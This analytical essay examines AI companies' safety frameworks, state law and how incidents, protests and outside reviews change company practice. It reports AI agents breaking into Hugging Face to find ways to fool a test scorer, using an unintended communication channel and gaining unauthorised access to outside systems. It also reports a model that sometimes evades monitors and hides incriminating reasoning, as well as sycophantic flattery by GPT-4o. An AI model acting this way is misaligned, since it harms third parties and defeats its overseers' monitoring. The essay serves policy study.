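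The first row shows the most important difference. Both documents describe the highest level of hacking ability in almost the same words. At that level, a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must stop developing such a model until it has specified safeguards. In the newer framework, OpenAI writes that it may approve a model for continued development when the remaining risk is acceptable. This implies that OpenAI might stop if the risk is unacceptable, but an attorney general could much more easily enforce an explicit promise.

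Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leaders could already reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, so the change to the group's role is smaller than it looks.

OpenAI's coverage of internal models also seems narrower than SB 53 requires. The law calls for a framework that addresses catastrophic risk from internal use in general, "including" the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. OpenAI applies its process to internal models only for that risk, and only in some cases, so the process might not cover an employee who used an unreleased model to help design a weapon. OpenAI could argue that its security controls address this danger. No court is known to have considered whether the narrower wording satisfies the law.

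The newer document is stricter in other ways. It covers risks that could lead to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The newer document also adds harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, though OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory, and it sets a 30-day deadline for explaining material changes. The description "watered-down" fits most of the clauses in the table but not the whole document.

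OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 and presented it as an addition to its Preparedness Framework. The company wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law, and that the new document applies the relevant parts of that approach to specific legal obligations. For European purposes, the document is only a public summary of OpenAI's safety and security framework, so the full version may contain more detail.

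This division makes sense, and a company that feared a fine for every missed ambition might publish fewer ambitions. But the promise to halt development is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI does not present as its framework under SB 53. Unless a court decided that the law also covered that document, OpenAI could drop the promise without having to publish a justification. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware do not preserve the text of either framework.

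SB 53 may give voluntary promises some legal force, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI said publicly that it was following its Preparedness Framework when it was not, California could seek a fine. OpenAI would have a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances.

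### Enforcement so far

No company is known to have paid a penalty under SB 53. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Not For Private Gain mentions the claim as one reason to question whether OpenAI complies with its Preparedness Framework, and cites a Fortune article reporting that OpenAI disputed the claim. No regulator or court is known to have ruled on it.

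The wording of a framework can make such disputes hard to settle. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment when the company uses models with a high level of hacking ability internally on a large scale. But it describes the danger of a model bypassing OpenAI's controls as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The requirement could be read as covering every model with that level of hacking ability, or only those that are also highly autonomous. Under SB 53, a fine could depend on which reading is correct.

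The watchdog made its claim more than three months before OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework. Anyone who accused OpenAI of a similar violation now would have to show that it breached the newer document, or persuade a court that the Preparedness Framework also counts as a framework under SB 53. The second argument is possible because the law defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks.

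Federal action could change the state laws before anyone settles these questions. IAPP describes a White House order that seeks to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would codify recent and pending state laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

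The European Commission may provide the first serious test. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. On December 4 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

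The companies disclosed the break-ins themselves, but it is undecided whether they broke EU law. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts this kind of testing beyond the Commission's reach. The reported questions are about containment and testing, not about whether either company reviewed its framework on time. Investigators who ask why containment failed may still want to know when each company last examined its safeguards and what it decided to leave unchanged. Neither American state requires companies to publish that information.

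## Changes forced by incidents, users, staff and critics between reviews

OpenAI promised to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year, and last revised it in April 2025. It announced a rewrite sixteen months later, four weeks after admitting that its models had broken into another company's systems. An incident, a protest or a leak can make a company act much sooner than a scheduled review. But the event's effect is harder to identify, because a company in trouble usually has several reasons to act at once.

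### The breach and the August announcements

OpenAI published the framework in December 2023. When it revised the text in 2025, it thanked outside researchers and other companies for their contributions and called the framework "a living document". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a line in which OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The line was still there in the summer of 2026 because OpenAI had not revised the document again.

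The rule on "critical" models mattered more that summer. OpenAI applies it during development, even to models it never plans to release.

In May 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research environment began exchanging messages through a channel nobody had meant them to use. In July, during a test of hacking ability, about 700 of them took part in a break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI did not find out for a week, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information that would help them fool the test's automatic scorer.

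| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool flags suspicious activity by the agents, and staff let the test continue |
| July 4 to 7 | Agents crash an internal server; OpenAI repairs it and resumes hacking tests |
| July 8 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| August 7 | OpenAI cannot rule out that its coming Astra model is at the critical level for hacking, and pauses some work on it |
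| August 18 | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training, describes its new monitoring and promises to update the framework |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its report on the breach, as do METR and Redwood |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts its largest training run |
| September 1 | OpenAI rates Astra critical and judges its safeguards sufficient |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

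The pause covered only part of OpenAI's model development. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explains that it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) placed the pause after the July incident, but OpenAI gave no exact dates. The company held back its largest planned run for longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued. Right after the breach, it had also stopped running its frontier models on research computers for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let jobs resume one at a time as they met stricter rules.

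In the new monitoring system, simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If a serious violation looks likely, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

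OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, where inference means running a model rather than updating it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) calls this "a fifth of the machine", which is too high. If a training run used, for example, 70% of its compute to generate the model's attempts and the rest to learn from them, monitoring every attempt would add 14% to the total (0.2 × 0.7). That is still a lot of expensive computing to devote to safety, and the company could have used it to train models faster.

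### Which event caused which change

OpenAI said it made the August changes mainly because of the breach and Astra's hacking ability, and that rapid progress in its research had made the work more urgent. The company states in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI would probably have slowed Astra even without the breach. It told Axios that the framework required the slowdown, and it acted the day after concluding that it could not rule out the critical level. The framework, written long before the event, seems to have worked as intended, though the breach may have made staff more cautious in judging the test results.

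There is stronger evidence that the breach led to the wider monitoring, because OpenAI had already received similar warnings and continued testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the alert of June 27, which responders traced to agents using their improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. Not For Private Gain also cites the server crash of July 4, after which the company resumed its hacking tests within three days. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

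The same company, with much the same people and policies, saw warning signs in June and let the test run, then stopped a whole class of work in July. Between those decisions, the agents attacked an outside company, which disclosed the attack publicly. Nobody can separate the effect of the harm from the effect of the publicity, but internal warning signs alone had clearly not been enough to stop the test. Under the new rule, work can continue after an alarm only if someone shows that the alarm is false, whereas in June the test continued unless someone decided it was dangerous enough to stop.

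The monitoring also fits the gap that the breach exposed, because OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning had not been running on the tests in question. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributed this to underestimating the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the safeguards already used for its public products would have prevented the incident. OpenAI therefore had much of the necessary technology in July but had not applied it to its own tests, and without the breach it might have gone on that way for some time.

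Political pressure is a rival explanation. Two members of Congress cited the breach when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. The breach helped to promote the bill, but the bill already existed. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the draft was dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders and to report certain incidents. The reporting rule would apply only outside "structured testing", which might have excused OpenAI from reporting this breach. OpenAI could still have been worried in August about the bill, and about its own plans to sell shares to the public.

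Altman's explanation was that the company was keeping its word. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety. He had a reputation to protect, but his explanation is plausible for Astra, where a written rule applied. It is less convincing for the breach, since no rule had stopped the tests in June.

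After the incident, OpenAI also asked two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, to analyse the agents' behaviour, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning. METR called this an excellent precedent. But OpenAI limited their analysis to July 7 to 13, which left out the June 27 decision. The reviewers could explain in detail how the agents behaved, but their brief did not cover why staff had let the test continue, which matters more for understanding how OpenAI makes safety decisions.

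### Astra came out before the new framework

In August OpenAI said it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards in both training and deployment, but it set no date, and by early December there was no sign of the rewritten version. On September 1 it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient under the existing framework, using a standard it had worked out over the previous few weeks and had not yet written into its policy.

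The safeguards were substantial. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the exercise that had led to the breach, to check whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach, tried this in 56% of trials without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI also added an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company extended the new monitoring to customer use of Astra whenever the model uses tools.

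In the same overview, OpenAI disclosed that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that these were artificial conditions and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. Even so, OpenAI had just made monitoring one of its main responses to the breach when it released a model on which part of that monitoring works less well.

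Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited group of organisations would get the model first and paying customers would get it within days. OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after the August 7 warning. It did delay the release, but it has not said when it would otherwise have released the model, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was.

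OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, covers research, internal use and public release in turn. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now takes place without an internet connection, work halts automatically if monitors detect that a model has gone online, and staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. These measures go further than those OpenAI announced in August, which suggests that the breach was still influencing its practice four months later.

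Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed on November 30 with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes safety standards for all developers. One of its principles is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going past each new capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." That is a little harsh, since the post does call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. But OpenAI's existing framework already contains the safeguards principle, without the details that the rewrite should have supplied.

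It is also somewhat unclear who would write it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### How users got GPT-4o back

Pressure from outside can also make a company less cautious. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model for over a year, and many people grew attached to its warm manner. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI later admitted that some expert testers had found the model slightly "off", but it had released the update anyway because the people who tried it liked it.

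On August 4, 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Three days later it launched GPT-5, which it described as less sycophantic, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Users protested immediately, and some described it as losing a friend. The next day Altman announced that paying subscribers could keep GPT-4o, and within a week it was back on the menu for all of them.

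The user protest almost certainly caused OpenAI's reversal on GPT-4o. Altman said the company had underestimated how much people valued certain things about the model, and the reversal came too quickly for much else to have influenced it. A technical fault on launch day made GPT-5 seem worse than it was, which probably made the protest bigger.

It is less clear that the users overturned a safety decision. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o along with several other old models, mainly to simplify its product, and had not presented this as a recall. The protest still kept in service a model whose weaknesses the company had described that same week. The number of complaints would have been a poor guide to the risk, because people who were happy with GPT-4o had good reason to complain about losing it, while those it had harmed were less likely to notice the harm or campaign about it.

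From September 2025, OpenAI also reduced the risk by sending some emotionally sensitive messages to newer models, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on February 13. The 2025 protest had kept the model available for about six more months. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, though that was probably hundreds of thousands of people. Many of them protested again, but this time OpenAI did not give way, citing the low usage and improvements in its newer models. It was also defending lawsuits from families who blamed GPT-4o for deaths, which may have influenced the decision as much.

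### Resignations in autumn 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk afterwards. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports at OpenAI, had resigned too. He called OpenAI's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

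Neither company is known to have changed a particular decision because of a resignation. It is also easy to link such departures to events that did not cause them. OpenAI's head of safety systems, for instance, announced his departure a few days before the Hugging Face attack, so he cannot have been reacting to it.

OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns that delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September, which they could do because they still worked there and could see the test results. On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. Mass departures might put more pressure on managers than a single one, but staff who have left so far have mostly changed the public debate. That could still affect the companies later through legislation or recruitment, though the effect would be hard to trace.

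### The leaked bill

On Friday, October 16, Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress. By the following Tuesday, the company had promised to rewrite part of it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent danger of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 treats as catastrophic, and the danger came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California and New York laws.

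Critics compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. The journalist Shakeel Hashim objected that the draft made it much harder to block models and let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

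Anthropic conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The timing and the company's explanation both suggest that the criticism prompted this decision. Congressional staff might eventually have demanded the same change, since many people usually review drafts like this one, but the critics could not have asked for it without the leak.

The concession was also smaller than the headlines suggested. The company called the wording imprecise, which implies that its aim was sound, and its promise did not cover the critics' complaints about licensing evaluators or blocking models. Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators a month before the leak, so the roadmap goal on them that it added on October 19 does not appear to be a response to the critics.

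### Anthropic's September commitment and November pause

Amodei made that commitment after a series of incidents with AI agents. Not For Private Gain notes that Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, in Anthropic's case after someone accidentally left them in an environment without proper isolation. The incidents are a plausible reason to want outsiders to watch more closely. Coxon's resignation the same month may have added to the pressure, but the evidence for that is mostly the timing.

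Some of this access would have existed anyway, because METR's study inside Anthropic was already under way. But the commitment made the access ongoing, widened METR's role, and may have prompted Altman's similar pledge.

The release pause of November 30 is the hardest case to explain. Axios reported in August that Anthropic believed it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Eadicicco reports that Anthropic paused releases in November to let safety catch up with development, but that reason would have applied in August too.

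Between those dates, METR had published its doubts about the August report, Anthropic had declared its AI research threshold met, the European Commission had reportedly begun asking questions, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Any of these could have contributed to the delay. The threshold declaration, made on November 10, fits Amodei's explanation best because it was Anthropic's own judgment that research was accelerating. But the safety framework did not clearly require a delay, so managers still had to decide on one.

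Anthropic may also have given up less by pausing than it appears. It had released Claude Mythos 5.2 only weeks before, and outsiders do not know whether another model would have been ready before January. Six weeks from November 30 is January 11, ten days after two of Anthropic's roadmap goals are due. The company might be using the time to finish work it had already scheduled, but the pause would still be useful because it would keep new models off the market until that work was done.

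### Speed, scale and durability

| Case | Time to first change | What changed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest over GPT-4o | One day | Paying users regained a model | Model retired in February |
| Hugging Face breach | Days after OpenAI learned of it | Training paused, monitoring and isolation expanded | Pause over, monitoring in use, framework not rewritten |
| Leaked bill | Four days | Promise to rewrite one part | No new text known |
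| Anthropic's 2024 self-review | About a year after the first policy | Looser testing rules, better elicitation | Replaced by later versions |
| METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Three weeks | Clearer claims and evidence | Report superseded in August |

Incidents and protests produced the fastest changes, and the breach produced the largest. No scheduled review in 2025 or 2026 is known to have stopped a training run or moved as much computing power to safety as OpenAI did in August. Scheduled reviews mostly changed wording, testing rules and the evidence that companies present. This is partly because incidents are serious enough to get attention, whereas most reviews take place when nothing has gone badly wrong.

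How long a change lasts depends more on the kind of change than on what prompted it. A pause is temporary by design. Monitoring lasts longer because engineers build it into the systems that run the models, and it stays until someone decides to remove it. A promise in a blog post is easier to forget, as happened with the missing framework. Written commitments do not always last either. Anthropic replaced its central one in February after more than two years.

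Companies also tend to fix what has just gone wrong. OpenAI isolated its tests and trained Astra not to repeat the behaviour seen in July, but paused training again in September after new disclosures about its agents. In a regular review, reviewers with enough time and evidence could look for dangers that have not yet caused an incident.

The Astra slowdown suggests that the two kinds of review work better together. OpenAI could act within a day because it had defined the critical level years earlier, when no model was close to it. It then spent weeks working out the safeguards because it had left that part of the framework for a later update. The annual review due by April 2026 would have been a good time to write that part.

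## How to measure whether a review changed anything

In July 2026 a panel of outside experts advised OpenAI to assess the dangers of a new model before its staff began using it widely. By September OpenAI had added an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. But OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in the meantime, and that breach is a more likely cause of the new test than the panel's advice. An outsider who traces each request separately can sometimes avoid crediting a review for a change it didn't cause.

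### Tracing a request in five steps

1. Record every request before the company responds. Note who made it, when, and which part of the document they wanted to change, and decide in advance what would count as adopting it. A long letter may contain six requests, and each needs its own entry.

2. Match the requests to changes between versions. It is safer to compare the two full texts than to rely on the company's summary. Anthropic's short summary of its March 2025 revision, for instance, left out a promise that the company had dropped. Changes that nobody asked for belong in the record too.

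3. Mark each change as clarifying, tightening or loosening. If the new text permits something that the old text prohibited, or removes a duty, it is looser. If it prohibits something new or adds a duty, it is tighter. If it does neither, it clarifies. Some changes do both, like Anthropic's redefined threshold for novel weapons. Two people should mark the changes separately and then compare their answers.

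4. Check whether practice followed. Test results, incident reports and release dates are better evidence than the new wording. METR's paired reviews, for example, show which sentences Anthropic rewrote, but for most of them there was no practice to check.

5. Ask whether the company had already planned the change. Look for a roadmap, an interview or a draft that predates the request. OpenAI was already considering a "grown-up mode" when its Model Spec survey found demand for one.

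The fifth step seldom gives a definite answer. The evidence is strongest when a company that had defended the opposite position names the comment and adopts something specific from it. Timing alone is weak evidence, since several people usually want the same change at once.

### An invented example

Suppose a company invites comments on its safety framework and receives 40 requests, of which it adopts 25.

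| Request | Received | Adopted | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarify a rule | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| Tighten a rule | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Loosen a rule | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 62.5% |

The company could truthfully announce that it had adopted 62.5% of the requests, but 20 of the 25 changes did not change its obligations. Among the remaining requests, people asked for tighter rules twice as often as for looser ones, but the company loosened four rules and tightened one.

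The overall rate is an average of the three separate rates, weighted by the number of requests of each kind: (25 × 80% + 10 × 10% + 5 × 80%) ÷ 40 = 62.5%. It therefore depends heavily on what people ask for. If people had sent 25 more requests for clarification and the company had adopted 20, the rate would have risen to 69% (45 of 65) without any change in how the company treated its critics. If a campaign group had instead sent 40 more requests for tighter rules and the company had adopted four, the rate would have fallen to 36% (29 of 80).

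The gap is unlikely to be luck, even with numbers this small. The company adopted five of the 15 requests to tighten or loosen a rule. If it had picked those five at random, there would have been only about a 1.7% chance that at least four were requests to loosen. The company may still have had good reasons for its choices. Perhaps the requests to tighten were badly drafted, and the requests to loosen pointed out obvious mistakes. The record should include any reasons the company gave.

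The last two steps can change the result again. Suppose the one tighter rule was a promise to test models before internal use, and the company had announced it in a roadmap two months before asking for comments. The consultation would then not have tightened any rules. If staff tested only two of the next three models, the company would also have only partly kept its promise.

A tally gives every request equal weight, even though some matter more than others. One new rule that stops a company from training a dangerous model would outweigh four extended deadlines, so it helps to describe the largest change in each direction alongside the totals.

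### Sixteen companies' promises to the White House

Nobody has published a full tally like this for an AI company, partly because most requests are private. Researchers who compare companies usually start from the companies' public promises.

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and watermarking, and Apple joined them in 2024. For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents the companies had released by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments, which would also make it harder to mark changes as tighter or looser.

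The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On protecting model weights from theft, 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores it describes.)

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company with excellent security and no public account of it would score the same as a company with no security.

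High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images, but many of them make no models that produce either. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but this also helps them advertise the models. Meta's partnerships with child safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child exploitation there.

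The study also has no "before" score, so it can't show what the commitments changed. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group was already doing. They recommend that companies report, for example after six months, what they did about each commitment and whether they acted differently because of it.

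### The July 2026 review

WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) attributes the finding in its headline to "a new third-party review", the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index is the fourth edition of a report card that the institute now publishes twice a year. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It also recruited the panel that advised OpenAI on internal use.

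The panel had seven members, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell, Sharon Li and David Krueger and the head of Encode, Sneha Revanur. They graded nine companies using evidence gathered up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades. Companies could also answer a survey about matters they seldom publish, such as whistleblowing policies and the terms they give outside testers, and five of the nine did.

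Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66, where an A is 4). OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. But most press coverage focused on the panel's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to danger. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had replaced them with anything durable.

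The finding holds for the two companies whose texts are easiest to compare, but OpenAI's change is older than Anthropic's. Anthropic gave up its central commitment in February 2026. For OpenAI, the panel cites the clause that lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a risky system. That clause dates from April 2025, and the institute had published two editions of the index since then. Russell goes further in a comment on the institute's website, saying that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The texts support the narrower claim that these companies have left themselves room to continue if their competitors do.

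The grades hardly reflect that Anthropic dropped its main promise. Its overall grade was the same as in December 2025, and its safety framework got the best mark of any company's, a B-. In the same edition, one panel member wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Both judgments can be right, because the panel graded each framework's quality, and Anthropic's was still the most detailed.

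Eight companies appeared in both of the last two editions. One grade rose, four fell and three stayed the same. Changes to the index may explain some of this movement, since the institute added a panel member and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. OpenAI's fall from a C+ to a C may also reflect a tiny drop in its score, which at 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+.

Disclosure also affects the grades. xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not answer the survey. Answering is one of the indicators, and without answers the panel has less to give credit for. The missing survey can't explain the whole drop, since the panel also criticised xAI over reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of children on a large scale. Companies can also earn credit for endorsing a statement the institute organised in 2025 against building superintelligence.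 That indicator measures agreement with the institute's campaign more than safety practice.

The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it. In a 2025 survey, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) ticked "yes" when the institute asked whether it had commissioned independent tests before releasing a model, but explained that it intended to share the model with certain organisations, which it preferred not to name. OpenAI gave a more useful answer in the 2026 survey, disclosing that outsiders had finished testing its model only after a period of broad internal use. The panel's advice addresses that gap.

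The panel made recommendations to every company, so an outsider can trace them. These three all ask for tighter rules:

| Recommendation | Text by early December | Practice by early December | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI should assess internal risks before broad internal use | Framework not rewritten | New alignment test before staff use a model | Hugging Face breach |
| OpenAI should stop its leaders overriding the Safety Advisory Group | Framework not rewritten | No known change | None needed |
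| Anthropic should restore its commitment to pause | Not restored | Release of new models delayed from November 30 | AI research threshold, planned share sale, questions from European regulators |

Neither company is known to have credited the index for any of this, and companies have said little about the index publicly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that after the previous edition, a Google DeepMind spokesperson promised to keep innovating on safety, xAI sent what looked like an automated reply ("Legacy media lies"), and six other companies did not immediately respond.

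### A scorecard for disclosure

Companies have worked more closely with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023. It awards up to 100 points for what a company tells the public about how it builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it.

| Edition | Average score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|
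| 2023 | 37 | Researchers searched public documents on 10 companies |
| 2024 | 58 | 14 companies wrote their own reports |
| 2025 | 41 | 7 companies wrote reports, and researchers compiled 6 more |

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, credit much of the 2024 rise to the companies' reports, which disclosed new information on about 17 indicators per company. This effect is unusually clear for a review of AI companies, because the companies wrote the reports at the researchers' request. But the effect was on disclosure, and a company that reveals how much energy it used to train a model gets the point regardless of the amount.

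The 2025 edition shows how much a score can rise through disclosure alone. The researchers sent every company its provisional scores and gave it a week to respond, which often led to long email exchanges and meetings. On average, each company clarified or corrected its information on 19 indicators and gained almost 10 points without any change to its model.

The scoring sheet for Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* covers disclosure of the pay, location and legal protection of the people who produce training data. OpenAI disclosed nothing and got zero, but a company that discloses it doesn't know would get the point. That rule is reasonable for a transparency index because the public learns something from the admission, but the admission doesn't change the workers' conditions.

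Scores also depend on how thoroughly the researchers search. For the six companies that wrote no report, the researchers searched by hand and also ran an AI agent. The agent found information they had missed on about 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on about 8. A company that writes no report can therefore lose points because the researchers overlooked something it had already published.

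The fall in the average from 58 to 41 is just as hard to interpret. The researchers raised their standards, and only 9 of the 100 indicators were unchanged, while 55 were new. They also scored four companies for the first time, two of which tied for the lowest score. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% in 2024, and that Anthropic was among those that stopped writing one.

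Part of the decline is real, since AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. To find out how much of the decline came from companies disclosing less, someone could rescore the 2024 reports by the 2025 standards or compare only the nine unchanged indicators, though nine is a small sample.

The results on model theft show that a scorecard can record what companies disclose about their security without establishing that their security has improved. In the study of the White House commitments, 11 of 16 companies had published no adequate evidence that they protected their model weights. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their security measures, and Wan and colleagues write that the index led to some of the new disclosures. The two studies covered different companies and used different criteria, and two researchers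 worked on both, so this is partly a team's account of its own influence. The public probably knows more than it did, but neither study tested whether the weights had become harder to steal.

### Drug regulators and their advisers

Other fields have kept better records for longer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside experts to vote on whether a drug is safe and effective enough to approve. The committee votes in public and the agency makes its own decision later, so researchers can compare the vote with the decision.

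*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions, 2008–2015* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) found that the FDA departed from 22% of its committees' recommendations. In about three-quarters of those cases, the FDA was stricter than the committee. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs, 2010–2021* (Daval and colleagues, 2023) found that the FDA departed from only 12% of votes. It approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported and about a third of those they opposed.

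The first study makes the agency look stricter than its advisers, and the second makes it look more lenient, at least on new drugs. The studies cover different products and years, and their results may also depend on when researchers recorded the agency's decision. If the agency rejects a drug that its committee supported, then approves it two years later, researchers who look only at the first decision will record a disagreement, while those who wait will record agreement. Anyone tracking what happens to requests made to an AI company must also decide how long to follow each one.

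A high rate of agreement is also poor evidence of influence, because the agency's staff and the committee read the same trial results and might well have reached the same conclusion separately. To measure the committee's effect, researchers would need to know what the agency was inclined to decide before the vote. The same problem applies to METR's agreement with Anthropic about the level of risk.

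The agency also chooses which questions to ask. Daval and colleagues found that it held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. The agency could have followed the same share of its committees' advice in both years while asking for much less advice in 2021.

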